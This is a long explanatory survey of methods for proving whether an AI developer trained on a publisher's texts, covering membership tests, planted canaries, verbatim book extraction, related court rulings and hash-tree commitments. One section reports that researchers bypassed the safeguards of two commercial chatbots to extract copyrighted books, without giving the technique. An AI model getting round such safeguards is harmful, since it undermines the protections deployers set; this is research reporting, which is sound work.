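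A method from June 2026 asks how much of a collection the developer used. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, need neither a real held-out set nor shadow models, which are models that a verifier trains to imitate the suspect one. They have so far tested it only on image generators. A different kind of generator redraws each suspect image, which gives a set of images that the developer cannot have used. The researchers also compress and restore the suspect images with the same software, so that both sets have similar digital artefacts. They then treat the suspect set's scores as a mixture:

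suspect scores = π × (scores of used images) + (1 − π) × (scores of unused images)

The redrawn images stand in for the unused ones, and a standard algorithm estimates the share π. For 1,000 images and one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best of four algorithms was off by an average of six percentage points. The procedure took 42.5 minutes on one processor, whereas training one shadow model would have taken more than 1,500 hours. On a diffusion model, a type of generator that builds images by removing noise, the average error was between 22 and 28 points, and the compression step made it worse. Łapacz and colleagues left out the case in which the developer used none of the images, so a claimant would need another test to show that any were used.

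### From a verdict to a list of documents

A publisher that shows a developer used its collection still can't say which articles the developer used. In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (November 2026), Niu, Ge and Huang try to determine both whether a collection was used and which articles were used, with known error rates.

They cut each document into chunks and combine several membership scores into one number per chunk. To learn the best combination, they need some documents whose use or non-use is already known. Each chunk then gets a p-value from its rank among chunks of unused documents. The document's score is the average of cot(πp) over its chunks, where π here means the number 3.14. This function is zero at p = 0.5 and about 318 at p = 0.001, so one strongly memorized chunk can raise the score of an eight-chunk document even if the other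 seven show no evidence of use. A plain average of the eight p-values would only fall from 0.50 to 0.44.

The document's own p-value comes from ranking its score among those of comparison documents that the developer did not use:

p = (1 + number of comparison documents scoring at least as high) / (1 + number of comparison documents)

If two of 99 comparison documents score as high as the article, p is 0.03.

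To test the collection, the researchers measure how far the suspect documents' scores differ from the comparison scores, then repeatedly shuffle which documents count as suspect. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the original one. This test responds to any difference, even when the suspect documents score lower than the others, so the verifier must also check the direction of the difference.

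To make the list, the verifier uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way of limiting false discoveries. It sorts the m documents by p-value and chooses an acceptable share of false accusations, q. It then finds the largest rank r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most r × q / m, and lists the first r documents. With 100 documents and q at 10%, it can list 20 if the twentieth-smallest p-value is 0.02 or less. On average over many audits, at most 10% of the listed documents will be unused, although a particular list may contain a larger share.

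With only 99 comparison documents, no p-value can be below 0.01. So for the publisher's 10,000 articles and a q of 10%, the list would either be empty or contain at least 1,000 articles.

Niu and colleagues drew 1,000 collections for each setting in their three main case studies. The table shows the results when the developer had used half of the documents.

| Documents and model | Training | AUC for one document | Collections detected | Used documents listed |
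|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers, Pythia 6.9B | Pre-training | 0.755 | About 75% with 30 papers, 100% with 100 | Under 10% |
| Synthetic texts, Pythia 2.8B | Further training, ten passes | 0.848 | 97% to 100% | Under 33% |
| Medical questions and answers, Llama 3.2 3B | Further training, two passes | 0.970 | 100% | About 75% |

The share of false accusations stayed below 10% in all three. The arXiv result is the most relevant to the publisher, because the publisher's articles probably went into pre-training. If that result carried over, the publisher could show that the developer had used the collection, but could name fewer than 500 of the 5,000 articles used. The test was also much weaker when the developer had used only a few of the documents. When a tenth of the synthetic texts were used, it detected 9% to 26% of collections.

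### When could a publisher meet the condition?

All these guarantees depend on exchangeability. If the developer did not use a suspect document, swapping its score with that of any comparison document must not change the probability of any result. An unused article ranked with 99 comparison articles is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 1% chance of coming first. The scores do not have to be independent.

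Niu and colleagues also show that if the real probabilities differ from exchangeable ones by at most δ, each error rate can rise by at most δ, for example from 5% to 5% + δ. Because δ applies to all the scores together, it can be large even when each score differs only slightly. In the earlier example, with 10,000 articles on each side and a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, δ would be above 0.9 and the guarantee would be worthless. The researchers saw a milder effect with the medical records. When they put more long answers in the comparison set, the share of false accusations went above 10% in collections where few records had been used.

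The publisher could meet the condition by finishing more articles than it needed, choosing at random which ones to withhold, and keeping those offline. Few newspapers would hold back hundreds of good articles for a lawsuit that might never come. Even if one did, other sites would copy and quote the published articles, so a positive result could come from training on those copies.

A publisher that starts looking for held-out text after the dispute has begun must use what it already has. Newer articles and unpublished drafts are as poorly matched here as they are in tests of single documents. Niu and colleagues still suggest using text published after the model's release, but leave open how to correct for differences in time and subject. The developer might have set aside a random sample of the publisher's articles for its own testing. That sample would be ideal, but the publisher would have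 to trust the developer that it was unused. Zhao and colleagues point out that an author could also be dishonest, deliberately supplying unusual held-out text to make an innocent developer look guilty.

Checking that the two sets use similar words is not enough. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the sets in their benchmark, the average date of the academic papers moved by nearly nine years, but the vocabulary measures hardly changed. A more useful check is to run the same test on an older model, released before any of the articles existed. If the test is also positive for that model, training on the articles cannot be the reason.

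### Benchmark contamination

AI researchers have the same problem with benchmarks, the sets of questions they use to compare models. If a developer trained on the questions and answers, the model's score may reflect memory more than ability.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that needs no held-out questions. The order of questions in a benchmark file is often arbitrary, in which case a model that never saw the file is no more likely to favor the published order than any other. The verifier computes the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order and in many shuffled orders. If the published order is more probable than all of 99 shuffled ones, the p-value is 0.01. A faster version cuts the file into about 50 segments, compares the probability of each segment in its published order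 with the average over its own shuffles, and pools the results.

The researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on text that included ten benchmarks. They detected all seven that appeared ten or more times and none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became feasible at about four copies. They then tested several open models and found little sign of contamination. The clearest exception was Mistral 7B, which had a p-value of 0.001 on a set of science questions. They considered this result borderline given how many tests they had run.

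The test by Oren and colleagues requires the collection's order to be arbitrary. They suspected that it was not for at least 14 of the component files of MMLU, a widely used knowledge benchmark. The test also misses cases where a developer paraphrases the questions or mixes them individually into other data. It would not suit the publisher's archive in date order, because later articles refer to earlier ones and any competent model might assign that order a higher probability.

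*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, June 2026) tested three other detectors outside the settings in which their inventors had tested them, using 25 models for which the right answers were known. The original dataset inference compares a benchmark with held-out text, and another version compares it with synthetic text. The third detector, CoDeC, shows the model another example from the same benchmark before measuring its confidence. The extra example usually helps a model predict an unfamiliar benchmark, so CoDeC treats a drop in confidence as a sign that the model was trained on the benchmark.

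Only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct. The table breaks down the errors. The Pythia columns cover collections of about 2,000 texts from the Pile, and the OLMo 2 column covers parts of three benchmarks that the model was not trained on.

| Detector | Correct overall | Used collections missed, Pythia | Unused collections flagged, Pythia | Unused benchmark parts flagged, OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
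| Dataset inference | 105 of 144 | 4 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 6 of 15 |
| Synthetic held-out text | 25 of 47 | 16 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 4 of 15, and 3 uncertain |

Dataset inference did well on the Pile, where the held-out texts were comparable. On OLMo 2, the researchers used each benchmark's test questions as the held-out set for its training questions. Dataset inference flagged the training questions of all three benchmarks, although the developer had used only one of them, so its correct answers on that one are poor evidence that it detected training. The training and test questions probably differ in difficulty or style, as articles from different years do. Dataset inference was right in 12 of these 18 cases, while a detector that always answered "not used" would have been right in 15.

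The synthetic method failed because the collections were too small. The generator had only about 2,000 texts to learn from, so a classifier could easily tell the endings it wrote from real ones. The number of correct results on Pythia rose from 12 to 23 of 32 when Zarzecki and colleagues used the inventors' synthetic texts, which came from a generator trained on nearly all the available data. The publisher's 10,000 articles might be enough, but a single author's work often would not be.

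The researchers also ran two of the detectors on commercial models with undisclosed training data. Dataset inference did not flag Google's Gemma 3 on a set of school mathematics problems, and CoDeC gave it low scores. The researchers inferred that Google had probably not trained it on those problems. These results are weak evidence of exclusion, because dataset inference had missed the training questions of a medical benchmark in all seven medical models they tested.

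## Planted marks and verbatim reproduction

A publisher can plant random strings in its articles in advance to create the closely matched comparison text that dataset inference needs. If it has not done this, it can check whether the model repeats long passages word for word, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. In both cases, the verifier can defend the false positive rate without retraining the model, which is not possible with ordinary membership tests.

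### A string drawn at random

Mapmakers have added fictitious streets to their maps, and dictionary publishers have added invented entries, to catch anyone who copied their work. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, propose the same trick for training data. Researchers call a random string planted for this purpose a canary. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. The test has four steps:

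1. The publisher writes down a set of candidate strings, X, and draws one of them at random, with equal chances for all.
2. It publishes that string with its articles and keeps the others to itself.
3. Once the model is available, the verifier computes the model's loss on every candidate and ranks them from lowest to highest.
4. The verifier concludes that the developer trained on the string if it is among the k lowest, where k was fixed in advance.

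Suppose the developer trained on nothing that contained the published string. The model would then have been the same whichever string the publisher had drawn, and so would its ranking of the candidates. Only k candidates can fill the k lowest places. Since the draw was equally likely to fall on any candidate, the chance that it fell on one of those k is k divided by the number of candidates, or less if there are ties:

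false positive rate ≤ k / |X|

The argument works for any model the developer could have produced, so the verifier does not need to know how the developer trained it or what else was in the data. If the test requires the published string to rank first among 1,000 candidates, the false positive rate is at most 0.1%. Accepting any of the first ten places raises that limit to 1%.

A model may happen to have an unusually low loss on one string. This was a problem in the toy example, where the article's loss was 0 or 1 depending on luck. It isn't a problem here because the publisher had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing that string.

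There are a billion nine-digit numbers, too many to score. The verifier can instead score the published number and 999 others picked at random. If the model was not trained on the published number, the chance of that number ranking first is again 0.1%.

The bound fails if the string was not drawn at random. A publisher that picks a string because it looks nice may pick one that any model can easily predict.

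The publisher also has to record the candidates and the rule before anyone tests the model. Otherwise a dishonest publisher could plant an easy string and later surround it with 999 harder ones. The publisher could leave the record with a third party or publish a hash of it. The record should list every mark the publisher planted, because a publisher that tests 20 marks at 0.1% each and reports only the best one has up to a 2% chance of accusing an innocent developer.

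The last condition is that the string must not influence other text on the web. Even if J. K. Rowling had drawn the name Harry Potter at random from a list, as Zhang and colleagues imagine, it would not meet this condition because so many other pages now mention it. A meaningless string in a part of the page that only web crawlers read is much safer. An article number in the web address would be a poor choice because other sites copy it whenever they link to the article.

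A positive result shows that the developer trained on text containing the string, but not where the text came from. A dishonest publisher could exploit this by posting the marked text on a site that the developer had permission to use. A publisher that wants to know which version the developer used could plant different strings in its own pages and in the copies it sends to syndication partners.

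### Marks in real models

The bound limits false accusations, but how often the test detects real use depends on how well the model has memorized the string. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) measured this in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, using small models they trained themselves and BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters.

In their own experiments, the researchers added the same random characters to the end of many documents. The string became easier to detect as they marked more documents, but marking more than about 200 gave little further gain. Longer strings were also easier to detect, because average loss varies less between long random strings than between short ones. Detection became weaker with more training data and stronger with larger models, and it stayed strong when the researchers increased both together.

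For BLOOM, the researchers used hashes that were already in its public training data instead of planting their own. The StackExchange posts in that data contain hashes that programmers had pasted into questions and error messages. A hash looks like a random string of digits and letters, so the researchers could compare the model's loss on these hashes with its loss on freshly generated ones. They estimate that a hash was reliably detectable, at a false positive rate of 5%, once it had occurred about 90 times. Some of the longest hashes, with 128 characters, were detectable after far fewer occurrences. One that occurred 12 times had a loss ten standard deviations below the average for freshly generated hashes. Repeats within a single document increased detectability much less than repeats across documents.

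A cautious verifier would rely only on the ranking. If a string ranks above 1,000 random alternatives, the false positive rate is at most about 0.1%, however large the gap. A gap of ten standard deviations would correspond to an extremely small error rate if the losses followed a bell curve exactly, but the ranking alone doesn't support that claim.

Meeus and colleagues planted their marks deliberately and had more difficulty. They worked with the team training CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. They inserted a different trap, a passage of 25, 50 or 100 tokens, into each of 7,500 public-domain books. Most traps were generated by another language model and inserted between one and 1,000 times, while the rest were excerpts from the books themselves, inserted 100 times. CroissantLLM was trained on each book twice. For comparison, the researchers prepared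 other passages in the same way and kept them out of the training data.

Generated traps of 25 tokens were barely detectable even when repeated 1,000 times, with an AUC of 0.557. For 100-token traps, the AUC was 0.552 with ten repeats, 0.639 with 100 and 0.748 with 1,000. Among the 100-token traps repeated 1,000 times, those made of surprising text had an AUC of about 0.8, compared with about 0.65 for predictable text. Two ordinary membership tests on books without traps had AUCs of only 0.513 and 0.524, so the traps allowed detection where those tests failed.

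The amount of training data per parameter helps explain the difference between 90 occurrences and 1,000. BLOOM had about two tokens for each parameter, and CroissantLLM had about 2,300. A small model trained on that much text has little capacity to memorize a meaningless string. Most commercial models probably fall between these two ratios, but an outsider who doesn't know the size of a model or its training data cannot tell how many copies would be enough.

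An AUC of 0.748 is too low to reliably rank one trap first among 1,000 candidates, but here the publisher can safely pool many marks. It could plant 100 different marks, each drawn from its own pair of candidates, and count how often the model's loss is lower on the published candidate than on the unpublished one. If the developer used none of the marks, each comparison has an even chance of going either way, and 75 or more wins out of 100 would happen about once in 3.5 million attempts. If the developer did use them, the publisher should expect about 75 wins at an AUC of 0.748. However, at 1,000 repeats per mark, the publisher would have to insert 100,000 passages, or ten in each of its 10,000 articles.

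Marks can also be hidden in the text itself. Wei and colleagues replaced some letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets, using a random key to choose which letters to replace. Readers don't notice the change, but the model receives different tokens. If many publishers used this method, their marks would weaken one another because the model would be trained on most of the possible replacements, a problem that random strings did not have.

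Another kind of text watermark, which Zhang and colleagues also consider sound, uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" half. A language model then writes or rewrites the text with a slight preference for green words. A model trained on the result picks up some of that preference. In published experiments, this was detectable when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. To use this method, a newspaper would have to let a language model rewrite its articles, and many would refuse.

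Most of these tests need the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services do not return. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes newer marks that consist of a cue and a reply. The publisher plants both and later checks whether the model answers the cue with the reply. If the publisher drew the reply at random from 1,000 equally likely options, a model that had never seen it would have at most a 0.1% chance of giving it in a single attempt.

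*SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) proposes five kinds of mark, including rare words, invented technical phrases and identifiers in code comments. Its results are more optimistic, but they come from 36,000 simulated trials that didn't involve a language model. Each trial drew 30 random numbers to stand for a model's log-probabilities, and a formula raised their average if the simulated model had "seen" the marks. The formula fixed in advance how much each type of mark, model size and number of marked documents would help. The overall AUC was 0.892, with detection rates between 33% and 78% at a false positive rate of 5%. For marks that had been completely paraphrased, the simulated AUC was 0.864. These results show how the test would perform if the formula's assumptions were right, but they can't confirm those assumptions.

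SIGIL also compares the planted marks with "matched control queries" rather than with strings that were equally likely to be chosen as marks. Unless the publisher chooses between marks and controls at random, the rank bound does not apply, and the verifier must again argue that the comparison text is similar enough to the marks.

### Deduplication, cleaning and work already published

Planted marks depend on repetition, which developers routinely remove from their data. Some delete only documents that are copies or near copies of others, so a mark repeated across 1,000 different articles survives. Others delete any run of 50 or more tokens that occurs elsewhere in the collection. That would reduce 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap to at most one, and Meeus and colleagues found a single copy almost undetectable. A 25-token trap would be too short to be deleted, but the model barely memorized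 traps of that length.

In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) try to get around deduplication by making every copy slightly different. They inserted ten versions of a 100-token trap into a book and further trained CroissantLLM on 100 such books. The AUC was 0.90 with ten identical copies, 0.87 when the other nine copies each differed from the original in four tokens, and 0.68 when they differed in 32. A single copy gave 0.59. Four replacements, spread evenly over the passage, were enough to break up the shared runs of 50 tokens that deduplication looks for.

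These results show that the model learns almost as much from near copies as from exact ones. But they come from further training on only 8.7 million tokens, where ten copies are a much larger share of the data than they would be in pre-training, so ten copies may not be enough in a commercial model.

Other cleaning steps also affect whether planted marks survive. Meeus and colleagues report that the common filters for odd-looking text did not remove their traps. They also put a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that a standard crawler collected it. But a developer may later extract the main article and discard the rest of the page, including the trap. Converting lookalike characters back to ordinary letters would erase marks that rely on them. A developer may do this as routine cleaning, which is not suspicious, or deliberately to hide its use of the articles. Wei and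 colleagues acknowledge that both of their marks can be removed.

A missing mark is no evidence that the developer left the articles out, because the developer may have stripped the marks and then trained on every article.

A publisher can add marks to its archive today, and they may show up in models trained on a later crawl, but it cannot mark copies that developers have already collected. If the 10,000 articles in the dispute went online without marks, the publisher's best hope of similarly strong evidence is that the model reproduces their text.

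### When a model repeats a long passage

Reproducing a passage is strong evidence that a model saw it in training if the request reveals little of the text and the text could have continued in a great many other ways. A model can continue "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" without having seen any particular document, and it can repeat a sentence from the user's request by copying it.

Zhang and colleagues express this with a rough version of the rank bound. Let P be the set of requests the verifier tries, and U the set of plausible continuations. If all the continuations were about equally likely beforehand, then:

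false positive rate ≲ |P| / |U|

Suppose the passage has 50 tokens, with two plausible choices for each. There are then 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, plausible continuations, so the chance of producing the right one by luck in 1,000 different requests is about one in a trillion. The number of plausible continuations grows with the passage's length but is smaller for formulaic text, so reproducing a standard copyright notice can prove little even if the notice is long.

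The bound for planted marks is a guarantee, but this one is not, because nobody drew the article at random or can count the plausible continuations. The verifier therefore needs a check on text that the model cannot have seen.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) carried out that check in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They studied models with publicly released weights, so they could compute the probability of a passage directly. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and multiplied the probabilities it assigned to each of the next 50. The whole continuation has a probability of 0.5% if every token has a probability of 90%, and about one in 10³⁵ if every token has 20%. They counted a passage as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

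They then tested Meta's Llama models on novels published in 2025, after the models' training data ends. Of about 62,000 overlapping passages in one novel, only the copyright notice and popular quotations reached a probability of one in a quadrillion, which is a trillionth of the threshold. Giving the model up to 800 tokens of the book to continue from did not change this. Testing a finite set of novels can't completely rule out false positives, but the gap leaves a large margin for error.

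A second check shows why the source remains uncertain. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, was not trained on whole copyrighted books, but Cooper and colleagues found that it had memorised passages in four places in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and lines from a speech by Barack Obama, which the model had very likely learned from other pages. Models from several companies had also memorised the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain lines that people often quote online.

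If a model repeats two paragraphs of a news article, the developer almost certainly trained on them. The text may have come from the publisher's site, a licensed partner, a pirated copy or a blog that quoted it. The verifier can search the web for other copies, but cannot rule out copies that have since disappeared. A passage or an error found in only one version would narrow down the source.

A summary is much weaker evidence than a quotation that a model was trained on a book. Authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but as Zhang and colleagues note, it could have learned enough to do so from the books' Wikipedia pages.

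### Whole books from open and commercial models

With this method, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 pirated books that Meta and others are known to have used. The researchers picked 100 of the books at random and chose the other 100 themselves, including popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. They started a new test every ten characters, so the tests covered almost every character of a book many times.

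Most models had memorised very little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B was the largest exception. Passages that met the 0.1% threshold covered about 96% of the first Harry Potter book and 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, which was in the random half of the sample. The researchers also had the model write out all of that Harry Potter book, given only its first few words. The result was nearly identical to the original, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

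Commercial chatbots are harder to test because they refuse some requests, filter their answers and often hide their token probabilities. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four chatbots, all since superseded, in August and September 2025. They gave each one the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Two continued the text directly, but the other two refused at first, and the researchers had to get past their safeguards.

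Without probabilities, the researchers had to judge the output itself. They counted only stretches of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order, because shorter matches could be coincidence. The table shows one run per model on the first Harry Potter book.

| Model | Safeguards bypassed first | Share of the book reproduced | Longest stretch | Cost of the continuation |
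|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The figures are not a ranking of the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. They are also not typical. The researchers tried 13 books, most of them chosen because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them, and most attempts yielded 10% of the book or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of four books, two of which, Harry Potter and George Orwell's *1984*, are still under copyright in the United States. As a check, the researchers also tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none could continue even its opening.

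For a famous book, a verifier can get very strong evidence from a commercial model for a few dollars. This is less likely to work for news articles. Wei and colleagues point out that a large model trained on a document only a few times will usually not memorise it word for word, and that most publishers' articles are not widely copied online.

### Reproduced text in court

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich case about song lyrics, both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. The court therefore did not need reproduction to establish training. The two sides disagreed about whether the models contained copies. GEMA showed that the chatbot produced the lyrics in response to very simple questions, such as what the refrain of a named song was. The court held that the lyrics were too long and complex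 for this to be a coincidence, and concluded that they were stored in the model. It did not require GEMA to identify which part of the model held them.

The judgment of 11 November 2025 concerned nine lyrics and the models GPT-4 and GPT-4o. According to the law firm MME (2026), the decisive point was that the models could reproduce whole lyrics almost word for word. The court also had evidence about probabilities. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a passage describing the probabilities of the memorised tokens as "often close to 100%". Cooper and colleagues used the same kind of evidence.

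OpenAI argued that users were responsible for what the chatbot wrote. The court disagreed and held that GEMA was entitled to compensation for the copies in both the models and the answers, as RTÉ reported. The court largely granted GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages. It dismissed a further claim that OpenAI had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters, according to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025).

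OpenAI appealed the judgment, and the appeal was still pending in January 2026, when Ahmed and colleagues published their study. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich court decided not to refer the case to the European Court of Justice, although it mentioned a Hungarian case, C-250/25, in which the European court was due to clarify some of the same questions. A higher court could accept all the technical findings and still decide that a memorised text is not a copy in the legal sense.

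In the United States, a central part of the New York Times's complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft is that ChatGPT repeated long passages of its articles. But in the first two American rulings on training and fair use, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judges noted that the authors who sued had no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books. Ahmed and colleagues stress that this lack of evidence does not show that the models had memorised nothing.

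How the plaintiff obtained the text may also matter. Cooper and colleagues, who include several lawyers, think the case against a developer is stronger if simple requests are enough, as in Munich. If a plaintiff's expert had to send thousands of requests or defeat the safeguards, a court might hold the expert partly responsible for the copy. That affects who infringed copyright, but it makes little difference to what the output proves about training, because a model can't produce thousands of words of a novel it never saw.

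### When the model reproduces nothing

Richard Kadrey, one of the authors in the case against Meta, wrote *Sandman Slim*, a novel in Books3. Cooper and colleagues compared it with the first Harry Potter book on three models whose developers had trained on Books3. The table shows how much of each book lay in passages that each model would reproduce at least once in 100 attempts.

| Model | Harry Potter | *Sandman Slim* |
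|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

All three models had both books in their training data. A verifier who took failure to reproduce a book as a sign that it wasn't used would have been wrong about *Sandman Slim* for all three models and about Harry Potter for Pythia. Average rates don't show how much of a particular book a model has memorised. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but nearly all of *1984*. The researchers conclude that authors will find it hard to bring claims about memorisation as a group, because a finding about one book may not hold for another.

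How much text a verifier can extract from a model also depends on how the verifier prompts it. About 12.5% of *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens.

A commercial model's safeguards can also prevent it from reproducing text it has memorized. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the first chapter of Harry Potter. When Ahmed and colleagues restarted at the beginning of each chapter, they obtained more text from several books, so the refusal had concealed some of what the model had memorized. If a developer strengthens its filters after a lawsuit begins, the model will reproduce less text even though its memorization hasn't changed.

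Ahmed and colleagues also extracted nothing from any of the four models for Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel in Books3. The result was the same for the novel from July 2025. The developers could not have trained on the newer book but may well have trained on the older one, and the test could not distinguish the two cases.

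## Committing to a dataset without showing it

A developer that left out the publisher's 10,000 articles cannot prove it from the model's behaviour, because a model trained on the articles may still reproduce none of them. The developer needs evidence about the data itself. It can start by publishing a commitment, a short value computed from the dataset that fixes the dataset's contents without revealing them.

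### Binding and hiding

The simplest commitment uses SHA-256, a standard function that turns a file of any length into a hash of 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The developer draws a long random number, called a salt or nonce, puts it in front of the document and publishes the hash of the two together:

commitment = SHA-256(salt ‖ document)

The symbol ‖ means that one string follows the other. To open the commitment later, the developer hands over the salt and the document, and the verifier recomputes the hash.

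A commitment is binding if the developer cannot later present a different document that matches it, and hiding if nobody can learn anything about the document from the published value. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for valuing training data, attributes binding to the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, which would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts by trial and error. It attributes hiding to the salt, because without it anyone who guessed the document could hash the guess and compare the result with the published value.

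### A tree of hashes

A single hash of the whole collection would bind the developer, but opening it would mean showing everything. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, lets the developer open one document at a time. Leaving salts aside for now, the developer builds a tree from four documents, A, B, C and D, as follows:

1. It hashes each document, which gives the leaves a, b, c and d.
2. It joins the leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives ab = H(a ‖ b) and cd = H(c ‖ d).
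3. It joins these two and hashes them again, which gives the root, H(ab ‖ cd).

The developer publishes only the root. Suppose the publisher wrote C. To prove that C is in the collection, the developer sends the publisher d and ab. The publisher computes c from its own copy, combines it with d to get cd, combines ab with cd, and compares the result with the published root. If they match, C was in the collection, and the publisher has confirmed this without seeing A, B or D.

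Doubling the number of documents adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. For 2³⁰ documents, or about a billion, a proof takes 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, which is 960 bytes. Proofs for all 10,000 articles would fit in 10 megabytes. The developer would have to store about two billion hashes, or 69 gigabytes.

A leaf can cover more than the text. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also includes in each leaf a label and a record of the document's source, licence and preprocessing. A verifier could use these records to estimate the licensed share of a collection from 1,000 random documents. If the verifier chose the positions after the developer had published the root, the developer could not substitute documents with better records. But the root also fixes any false entries, whether they are mistakes or lies. If the developer recorded a pirated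 book as licensed, the proof would confirm only that the entry had not changed since the root was published.

### Proving that a document is absent

In an ordinary tree, the developer would have to show every leaf to prove that a document is missing. Sorting the leaves by hash value makes a short proof possible. Suppose, with two-digit hashes for simplicity, that the four leaves are 12, 35, 61 and 88, and the publisher's article has the hash 47. The developer shows that 35 and 61 are in the tree, in the second and third positions. Since 47 would have to come between them, the article is not in the tree. With a billion documents, the two neighbours and their proofs take less than 2,000 bytes.

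The proof works only if the whole list is sorted. A dishonest developer could commit to 12, 35, 61 and 47, then show that 35 and 61 are neighbours to make it appear that 47 is absent. Somebody must therefore check the order of all the leaves, or the developer must prove cryptographically that they are sorted.

Sun and Zhang (2023), in *PoT*, have a trusted verifier, such as a government agency, do the checking. The verifier first endorses the commitment to the dataset and the model, and copyright owners then ask the developer about their own works. Sun and Zhang tested the membership proofs on a collection of 50,000 small images. With SHA-256, proofs that 1,000 other images were absent took 7,163 hashes and 53 milliseconds to verify, while proofs that 1,000 images were present took 246,158 hashes and 17 seconds. These sizes are consistent with a tree that has one level for each bit of the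 hash, where the path to a missing item ends at the first empty branch.

Sun and Zhang report 100% accuracy for their proofs, against at most 63.7% for membership inference. The two figures measure different things, since membership inference estimates whether a model learned from an image, while the tree shows whether an identical file is in the committed collection. The researchers drew the images outside the collection at random from a separate test set and did not examine how the proofs treat edited copies.

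### Edited copies and fuzzy fingerprints

For text, edited copies are the main weakness. Routine cleaning changes an article's hash, so even an honest developer may validly prove that the publisher's version is absent from a dataset that contains a cleaned copy. Shen and colleagues consider this reliance on exact matches a key drawback of cryptographic methods, and think it may limit them mainly to records with only one possible form, such as metadata and training timestamps.

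A fuzzy fingerprint changes only a little when the text changes a little. One kind is the set of hashes of every run of, say, eight consecutive words. A 500-word article has 493 such runs, and changing one word in the middle alters eight of them, so the edited copy still shares 485 runs with the original. The developer could also use the runs as the leaves of a sorted tree. A billion such articles would produce about half a trillion runs, but the tree would need only 39 levels, compared with 30 for a tree with one leaf per article.

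The parties must then agree on how many shared runs count as a match. Two newspapers that quote the same speech share many runs, even if neither copied the other. Comparing 10,000 articles with a billion documents takes ten trillion comparisons, so even a false-match rate of one in a billion would produce about 10,000 false matches, an average of one per article. Requiring more shared runs would reduce false matches but would miss short extracts.

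Runs of words are also easy to break on purpose. A developer that replaced every eighth word would leave no run of eight intact. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models reproduced a text even though none of its original word runs was in the training data. A developer could therefore comply with a rule about shared runs and still use the work.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) compares features, which are numbers that a program extracts from an item to describe its content. The developer proves that the features of every training item differ enough from those of the claimant's work. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing except that this statement is true. The paper tests this on a collection of flower photographs. For news, features that captured meaning might catch a paraphrase, but they would probably also flag another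 newspaper's independent report of the same event.

### Who should be able to search?

If the developer published all its leaves without salts, the publisher could hash its articles and search the list without asking anyone, much as online platforms check uploads against hash lists of known illegal images. But a competitor could do the same with every page of a public web crawl to learn which pages the developer had selected. That selection may be the trade secret the developer wants to protect.

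Publishing only the root reduces the leak but does not stop it. The proof for document C included d, the hash of document D, and a proof of absence exposes two neighbours. Anyone who receives such a proof can test guesses about those documents. Guessing can be very fast when there are few possibilities. Hetz, Schneider and Weinert (2023), in *Scaling Mobile Private Contact Discovery to Billions of Users*, note that ordinary hardware can recover a phone number from its hash in less than 0.1 milliseconds. A competitor checking for a web page can download the page instead of guessing its contents.

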